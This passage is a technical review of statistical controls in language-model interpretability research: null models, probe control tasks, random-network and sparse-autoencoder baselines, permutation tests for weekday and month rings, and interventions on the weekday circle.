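The method solves for the numbers $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ so that the variances add up to the observed eigenvalues. For the times, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, this means

$$\sum_{j,k}\frac{1}{a_i+b_j+c_k}=\lambda_i ,$$

and the conditions for neurons and experimental conditions have the same form. With 60 times, 100 neurons and 100 conditions, there are only 260 unknowns. A full covariance matrix for the table's 600,000 entries would have about 180 billion. Elsayed and Cunningham also describe a second method, which shuffles the real data and then adjusts the result to restore the covariances.

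They tested two published findings. In the prefrontal cortex, earlier work had found directions in the population's activity that could be used to read out a stimulus and the animal's decision. Surrogates with all three sets of covariances gave readouts about as clear. The original readouts are still real features of the recordings, but they add little to what the covariances already imply and don't need a separate explanation. In the motor cortex, earlier work had found that the population's current state during a reach predicts how it will change next, as in a simple dynamical system. The surrogates reproduced this much less well, even when they kept all three covariances.

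To adapt the same recipe to a weekday ring, one can treat the seven days as the conditions and the activation's entries as the neurons. The null model then has to destroy the covariance across days and keep only the covariance across the activation's entries. The PCA plot of the seven centroids depends only on their inner products, which are essentially the covariances across days. A surrogate that keeps those covariances will show nearly the same ring in the same order if it varies in many dimensions. A test against it would find nothing significant, because the claim that neighboring days are similar and distant days are not is itself a claim about covariance. The full surrogate, which keeps the covariance across days as well, would suit a further claim, such as a rule that links the weekday's position in one layer to its position in the next.

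### Control tasks for probes

A probe can succeed by memorizing its labels instead of reading a property from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a task that only memorization can solve. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks is its selectivity:

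| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four look equally good on the real task, but the larger non-linear probe learned random labels almost as well. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 vs. 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

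For a circular probe, the matching control is a circle with the day names shuffled. With five components, the probe's expected $R^2$ on this control is 0.83, so even a perfect weekday ring has a selectivity of only 0.17. A perfect ring's selectivity is 0.67 for weekdays with two components and 0.55 for months with five.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks of this kind are unnatural. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. This objection matters less for weekdays, because "Monday" has a single place in the real week too, than for years, where shuffling removes all smoothness and makes the control much harder to fit than any sensible alternative.

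Controls can also preserve part of the data's structure. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

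The same idea would suit weekday questions such as "two days from Monday is". Shuffling the days only among prompts that contain the same number would preserve everything that varies with the number, whereas an unrestricted shuffle would mix the effects of the number with those of the day.

### Untrained networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. One version replaced every weight with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training. As another control, they kept the trained network but gave it a new random vector for each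 occurrence of a token.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 sampled latents, using the text that activated each one. It then judged from each explanation whether highlighted tokens in other text activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored near chance. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low.

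At every layer of the randomized networks, most latents fired on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained networks.

A readable "Monday" latent is weak evidence that the network has learned anything, because even a random network gives each token its own vector, which an SAE can find. The explanation scores do not test the interesting claims, which are that the weekday latents span a common plane and that the days appear in order there.

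The result of a random-network control depends on which parts of the network are random. If a ring of months survives when the weights are random but the embeddings are trained, the embeddings probably supplied it, since simple word embeddings already contain one. If the embeddings are random too, the twelve months should be roughly equidistant, but a random attention layer still mixes in vectors from nearby words. Averaged over many sentences, the "December" centroid could contain more of "ski" and the "August" centroid more of "beach", which might be enough to produce a faint ring. Such a ring would show that no learned computation is required, though it would not make the trained network's ring false.

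Another null model leaves the network unchanged and randomizes part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the decoder directions at random values, fixed the encoder, or kept each decoder direction close to its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding concepts in single latents or small groups of them, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model. In a separate test on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

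A search for shapes could use an SAE with frozen decoder directions as its null model, clustering the latents and scoring the clusters as before. If the directions are uniformly random, though, the test is too easy. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so no two latents would reach a threshold of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues also describe a stricter version that draws the directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations, but many of these directions would be nearly parallel and would merge into one huge cluster. This is because a single principal component holds most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that its share is 78% in Gemma 2 2B and 97% in GPT-2, mostly because of a few enormous activation values. Removing the first component from both the real activations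 and the null model would make the comparison more useful.

### The order of seven days and twelve months

A permutation test for order is simple enough to do by hand. Seven names can fill seven places in $7!=5{,}040$ ways. A ring can start at any of its seven places and run in either direction without changing the order, so the number of distinct circular orders is

$$\frac{7!}{7\times 2}=360 .$$

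If every circular order of the seven weekdays is equally likely, the chance of the calendar order is $1/360\approx0.0028$. A p-value based on order alone can't be lower than this, however many prompts a researcher collects. A better measure of fit doesn't lower this limit if it ignores where the ring starts and which way it runs, because there are still only 360 different ways to label the points. Twelve months have $11!/2=19{,}958{,}400$ possible orders, so the smallest p-value is about $5\times10^{-8}$.

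These figures get worse quickly if the researcher tolerates a mistake after seeing the plot:

| Result accepted as a ring | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0.0028 | 0.00000005 |
| Perfect, or with two neighbors swapped | 0.022 | 0.0000007 |
| Perfect after leaving out at most one item | 0.081 | 0.000005 |

The last row matters in practice because researchers have a good reason to leave out "May", which has other meanings. A ring of the remaining eleven months can still easily be statistically significant, but a weekday ring with one day out of place would not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

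Assuming that every order is equally likely also makes the p-value too small. Saturday and Sunday are both associated with the weekend, so they would probably be close together even in a network that had learned nothing else about the calendar. Only 120 of the 360 orders put them side by side. If the null model is restricted to those orders, the p-value for a perfect week rises to $1/120$, or about 0.008.

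### Bonferroni and false discovery rate corrections

In a search of 1,000 clusters of seven ordered items each, about 2.8 would have a perfect order by chance, and the probability of finding at least one would be 94%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. At a level of 0.05, each of 1,000 tests would need a p-value below 0.00005. A perfect weekday order has a p-value 56 times that threshold and would pass only with 18 or fewer tests. A perfect month order could pass with nearly a million tests.

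Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. This limits the expected share of false results among those a researcher accepts, instead of the chance of accepting even one. In the usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, one sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{0.05\,k}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. With 1,000 clusters and p-values of $1/360$, this takes at least 56 perfect orders. About 2.8 of those would be accidents, which is the permitted 5%. A lone weekday ring fails this test as well.

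The full correction would be too strict for the search by Engels and colleagues, because most of their 1,000 GPT-2 clusters didn't contain seven items with a natural order. If a researcher identifies the weekday cluster from its tokens before looking at their positions, there is only one order to test and 0.0028 is the right p-value. The correction applies when a researcher looks through many plots for anything that forms a sequence, because people can easily invent an order after seeing the points.

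The number of null datasets also limits how small a p-value can be. With about 200 comparison clusters, Setlur's p-values for rings in GPT-2 could not fall below about 0.005. Passing a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 clusters would have required about 20,000 comparisons. Even under the false discovery rate procedure, 100 clusters would have had to reach the minimum p-value together to pass.

### Hidden choices that multiply the tests

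A paper that shows one ring may have examined many plots to find it. The researcher chooses a layer, two components to plot, the number of clusters and the wording of the prompt, and each choice multiplies the number of tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one perfect order would grow like this:

| Choices tried | Tests | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plot | 1 | 0.3% | 0.000005% |
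| Every pair of the first five components | 10 | 2.7% | 0.00005% |
| … in each of 12 layers | 120 | 28% | 0.0006% |
| … with three different numbers of clusters | 360 | 63% | 0.002% |
| … and two prompts | 720 | 87% | 0.004% |

The true inflation is smaller because the tests are correlated. Neighboring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information, so an order that appears in layer 7 will probably appear in layer 8. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this correlation, so it corrects too much.

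An exact alternative is available for weekdays. For each of the 360 orders, the researcher renames the days in the same way everywhere, runs the entire search over layers, components, clusters and prompts, and records the best fit found anywhere. If the calendar order has a better best fit than all 359 others, its p-value is $1/360$, and no further correction is needed for the choice of layer, component, cluster or prompt. This requires about 260,000 fits, but each uses only seven points in a plane. For months, the researcher can sample 10,000 random orders instead. The method requires the researcher to list every choice they tried, including those that led to discarded plots.

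Engels and colleagues are fairly open about their choices. They had SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 and show the circles in layer 7. They trained SAEs for three layers of Mistral 7B but report clusters only for layer 8. They state that their plots use the components that show the circles most clearly. Their automatic score avoids that choice by averaging over four fixed planes. The choice of ranking also matters, since the months come 28th under one ranking and 105th under the other. Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 900. The agreement between the scores and the researchers' visual judgments is therefore not luck, but both were based on the same point clouds, so it doesn't show that the circles would stand out from a null model.

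### Replication across seeds and models

Testing on new text gives little protection against an accidental order, because a network that happens to place its seven weekday vectors in calendar order will keep them in that order for every batch of sentences. Another network trained from a different start is a better test, since it may not show the same order. Two independent networks would both have a perfect weekday order by accident once in $360^2=129{,}600$ cases, a p-value of about 0.000008, which passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 clusters. Finding circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B is therefore much better evidence than finding one in either alone. Both networks may have learned the order from similar text, but then the order would not be accidental.

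Training a second SAE on the same network tests whether the first SAE created the shape. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in that SAE. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

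The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and their explanations mentioned word fragments more than three times as often. To allow for the lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but this still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones. The difference in activity shows why a comparison group should match in frequency.

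They also found that the unstable latents from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. This fits the idea that an SAE can cover a curved feature in many equally good ways. But the subspace is large, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), and two random subspaces of that size overlap by about 60%. The result therefore makes reproducible planes plausible but does not identify any.

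Counting recurring latents could even mislead a search for rings. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If an SAE covers a plane with four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them. All four latents in another SAE would then count as recurring, even if that SAE had rotated the whole set. It is better to compare the planes. If $U$ and $V$ are matrices whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each plane, the overlap

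$$\tfrac12\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

is half the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$. It equals 1 for identical planes and averages $2/768\approx0.003$ for random planes in GPT-2. A weekday plane that recurred with an overlap near 1 would be convincing evidence that the SAE had not invented it.

Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions, and found that on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. They attribute this to the dominant first component, which each SAE rebuilds from a different set of latents. When they removed that component before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. This component can also hide how much detail an SAE loses. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of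 the variance outside the first component, where a ring could easily be.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at the smaller sample sizes, so a good reconstruction score doesn't mean that clusters of latents will recur.

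### Which controls the papers on shapes ran

Engels and colleagues checked their search on synthetic circles, compared the weekday cluster with typical clusters, and included baselines in their interventions. Their main text reports no tests with shuffled day names, random groups of latents, unrelated word lists, untrained networks or repeated SAE seeds. The weekday result is still unlikely to be an accident, because the days appear in calendar order in two models. The missing controls matter more for the other high-scoring clusters, which have no known order to support them.

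In their check for continuity, phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activations towards the next day, but the main text doesn't compare them with phrases unrelated to time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made that comparison in *Spokes, Not a Ring* and found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also identified the weekday plane using a random third of their 49,678 text excerpts and analyzed only the rest. Their other controls were comparing weekdays with other capitalized words and including random directions of the same length in their interventions. They ran the study on three models.

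Other papers on shapes used some of the same controls. Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the dates and added noise to random subspaces, but did not hold out label values. Karkada and colleagues compared seasonal words with number words, which is close to a test with an unrelated word list. Gurnee and colleagues used a random attention head as a control.

The easiest missing control to add is usually shuffled labels, which needs no new activations and takes minutes. Testing random groups of latents requires new reconstructions but no training. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so most groups have enough compute to train another SAE with a frozen decoder or a second seed. Repeating the search on an untrained version of Mistral 7B would take about as much compute as the original search, because it needs new activations and new SAEs.

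## The weekday circle, tested by intervention and re-examined

Null models can show that the weekday circle is not an accident, but not that a language model uses it. To test that, Engels and colleagues moved activations from one point on the circle to another, and the model's answers changed to match. Later experiments support the finding that a day's position affects the answer, but count against the claims that points between the days mean something and that the model does its arithmetic by moving around the circle. None of these experiments proves that the circle is irreducible.

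### The weekday and month questions

The weekday task has 49 questions, which combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days. The month task has 144, with twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months. Engels and colleagues took the day or month with the highest score as the model's answer:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
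| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing at modular arithmetic on weekdays and months, so Engels and colleagues ran their interventions only on Mistral and Llama. The theory of Karkada and colleagues explains how a model can have a circle without using it, since word statistics alone can produce one.

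The two models make different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers, 13 are one day too early, while 11 of Llama's 20 are "Tuesday". Both models fail almost completely when the same problems are written as explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their success with weekdays doesn't come from a general ability to do modular addition.

### Moving a day to a new position

The intervention uses the plane of a circular probe, which Engels and colleagues fitted to the five leading principal components. For the question "two days from Monday is", it works as follows:

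1. Run the model up to a chosen layer and take the activation at the "Monday" token.
2. Pick another day, such as Thursday, and compute its ideal position on the circle.
3. Set the activation's coordinates in the plane to that position.
4. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the scores for "Wednesday", the original answer, and "Saturday", the answer for Thursday.

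Written out in full, the new activation is

$$x^{*}=\bar{x}+V^\top P^{+}\big(c'-PV\bar{x}\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, $V$ projects onto the five components, $P$ is the probe, $P^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse (which maps a point on the circle back into the five components) and $c'$ is the new day's position. Applying the probe to $x^{*}$ gives exactly $c'$. The method uses only the label "Thursday" and never an activation from a question about Thursday.

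Step 4 is there because the model may also represent the day outside the plane. If the rest of the activation still encoded Monday, it could interfere with the new position.

The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. The measure of success is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, averaged over 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. A negative difference means the new answer is more likely. For example, a difference of −2.58 makes it about 13 times as likely as the original.

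Engels and colleagues compared setting the point on the circle with three baselines. The first replaced the whole activation at that token with the activation from a question about the new day. The second replaced only the five leading components, and the third replaced the whole activation with the average. In early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as the first baseline and usually better than the second. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

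The comparison with the five components is somewhat unfair, because that baseline left the rest of the activation intact, while the circle intervention averaged it out. Averaging out the rest in both cases would have been a better test. The comparison with the whole activation is more impressive, because intervening on two coordinates had almost as much effect as intervening on all 4,096.

### The plane from the sparse autoencoder

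A probe with five components can fit seven days in almost any order. A stronger test therefore uses the plane that Engels and colleagues found by SAE clustering, without labels or arithmetic questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted in this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, slightly worse than the ordinary probe's −2.58.

The researchers then applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6. The ordinary probe stopped working, with a difference of 0.029, while the SAE plane gave −2.32. A plane that the model uses should work in both of these nearby layers, so the ordinary probe had probably fitted details specific to layer 8. The SAE plane's success in both layers is arguably the study's best evidence that the model uses the circle, though it comes from one SAE and one task.

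### Early evidence of continuity

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions that no weekday occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the circle's center, ranging from zero to twice its radius, and recorded which day the model answered with. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so they concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle.

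This supports the claim about angle but provides little evidence about continuity. The researchers recorded only which of the seven possible answers won. The plane would divide into seven wedges whether the model treated the angle as a continuous quantity or rounded it to the nearest day.

They addressed continuity more directly by testing phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which shifted Mistral's activations towards the neighboring days. But they observed this shift at layer 30 of 32 without intervening on it, so the test can't show whether the model uses it.

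Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reported evidence that seems stronger. They asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. As they moved an activation along the curve, the model's probability shifted steadily from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line between distant days, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors.

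They also drew a curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but a high correlation is expected because both curves pass through the same seven days in the same order. Any two days are the same number of steps apart (one, two or three) on both curves, so the correlation would be close to 1 for almost any pair of such closed curves with fairly even steps.

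### Seven spokes

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues argued that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and most of the results they give are for Llama.

They drew the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues but moved activations along it at layer 2, which left nearly the whole network to process the change. They used sentences that don't call for a weekday as the next word, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output barely changed near each day's point on the curve and changed quickly between those points. Moving activations at layer 28 still gave smooth changes. The same contrast appeared on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, so the smoothness in their results seems to come from intervening so close to the output.

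Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation about seven eighths of the way through the network. The table shows how many times stronger the effect was between days than at them:

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
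| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the regions of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from each day, forming the "spokes" of the title. Earlier studies had found that networks tend to be less sensitive around activations that real text produces, so Gupta and colleagues take the seven regions as a sign of seven real states. They acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable this sign is. The contrast is small in most directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only around the ring. The day names account for part of the pattern, which weakened but remained when the researchers excluded those words from the output.

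Their tests of what positions between the weekdays might represent are easier to interpret. Using sentences that gave a clock time and a day, they found that 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the time of day rotated the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday activation halfway towards a neighboring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but apparently not as a position between two weekdays.

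Alternatively, a point between two days could represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers tested this with 6,720 sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became less certain, activations moved inward along one day's spoke, and their average distance from the center fell by 21% to 27%. When the wording favored the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke instead. This result is clear for days two or three apart. For neighboring days, where a point between the days would make the most sense, the two groups of activations overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

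Context mostly shifts the activations for all seven weekdays together, rather than turning one day towards the next. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, which seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters.

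These results contradict the idea that the ring is a continuous scale of time, and they weaken both earlier pieces of evidence for it. The evidence that the weekday activations are in calendar order and have a causal role still holds. When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday token along the ring in arithmetic questions, the model gave the matching answer about 70% of the time in layers up to 14. They didn't test months or report results for words like "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. But a model without a continuous scale could also put "weekend" there by adding a little of Saturday and a little of Sunday.

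The new results also affect the question of irreducibility, because seven separate spokes count as a mixture under Engels and colleagues' exact definition. No reply seems to have been published by early December 2026. Engels, Michaud and Fel, who worked on the earlier studies, commented on a draft of the paper.

### Adding days as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The paper had looked for a process like the one in small networks trained only on modular addition, which use circles to compute their answers. For weekdays, such a process would move between seven points on a circle.

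They located the calculation with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a subspace until swapping its contents between two prompts changes the output in a specified way. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the duration at the final token worked over 95% of the time. Just after the block, success for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work. A circular probe could find the starting day or month at its own token throughout the network, but it couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the two inputs in layer 18.

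To check that the intermediate result was a number, Feucht and colleagues moved it between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from months to addition gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Results of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but transferring them produced different numbers.

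This is hard to reconcile with arithmetic on a twelve-month circle, where three and fifteen would be the same point. It also fits the models' failure on explicit modular arithmetic. The model does use circles at layer 18, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving points on these circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that the model also uses information outside them.

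The earlier interventions still show that the weekday token's activation determines which day enters the calculation, but not that the calculation itself is circular. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer at Mistral's final token in layer 25, after subtracting everything that the starting day and duration explained separately. But a model that adds ordinary numbers could still have circles for both the starting day and the answer, as Llama 3.1 8B does. Nobody has repeated Feucht and colleagues' full analysis on Mistral, so Mistral could use a different method from Llama.

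### Patches that work through dormant pathways

An intervention on a subspace can succeed even if the model normally ignores that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 .$$

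Only the third unit copies the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are $(1,0,1)$, and a researcher replaces the component along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with its value from an input of 5. The hidden values become $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The swap works perfectly, although the direction combines a unit that the output ignores with one that is normally inactive.

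The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. They used DAS to find one direction in an MLP block and another in the residual stream. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% removes the preference entirely:

| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
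|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole activation didn't help at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that the first check also rejects the third unit of the toy network, which does the copying. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect. They also note that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that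 the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that a large shift in preference from a single block matters even if the answer stays the same. The reply is convincing about the first check, but in practice a successful swap still may not reveal how the model normally works.

The weekday interventions are less exposed to this problem than the MLP example. They act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider safer because later layers receive a token's information through it. Replacing the whole activation also worked. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to the names of the days rather than to the model's output. They also limited it to directions with high variance, and a dormant direction hardly varies. However, setting everything outside the plane to its average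 creates an activation that no real sentence produces, so some unusual pathway could still contribute.

### A circle or seven separate directions

Even an intervention that works through the normal pathway can't show that the model represents the days as a circle. Suppose that each day has its own direction, all seven are perpendicular, and later layers read each one separately. A researcher can still choose a plane in which the seven days form a heptagon. Setting the activation to Thursday's corner of that plane gives the seven directions strengths of

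$$\frac17+\frac27\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m}{7}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of steps from Thursday. Thursday has the highest strength, so the model would choose the right day. Sweeping the angle would also produce seven neat wedges. All of this would work equally well if the researcher had put the days in a random order.

The size of the effect gives some evidence against this account. If the model used seven perpendicular directions, the circle intervention would produce on average a third as much difference as replacing the whole activation, assuming that later layers respond linearly. In early layers of the real models, it did almost as well as replacing the whole activation. But Gupta and colleagues found that later layers seem to move activations towards the nearest day, which could restore a weak signal to nearly full strength.

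Leaving one day out would be a more decisive test. A researcher could fit the plane and the circle without the questions about Wednesday, using only two or three components, and then move another day's activation to the gap between Tuesday and Thursday. If the days form a flat ring, the model should answer as if the question were about Wednesday. If each day has its own direction, the new activation would contain none of Wednesday's direction, and the model would probably answer for Tuesday or Thursday. Repeating this for all seven days would take only seven small fits and a few hundred runs of the model.

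A positive result would show that the model uses the plane, but not that the plane is irreducible. To test irreducibility, researchers could restrict the intervention to a single line within the plane and try many angles. If swapping the position along some line were enough to switch the answer for every pair of days, the model would need only one dimension. If no line worked, the plane would be minimal under Engels and colleagues' intervention-based definition. Researchers would then have to check whether the plane splits into two perpendicular parts whose effects simply add up. Neither test would cover the space between the days. Testing that requires a concept with real intermediate values, such as color, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as a next step.
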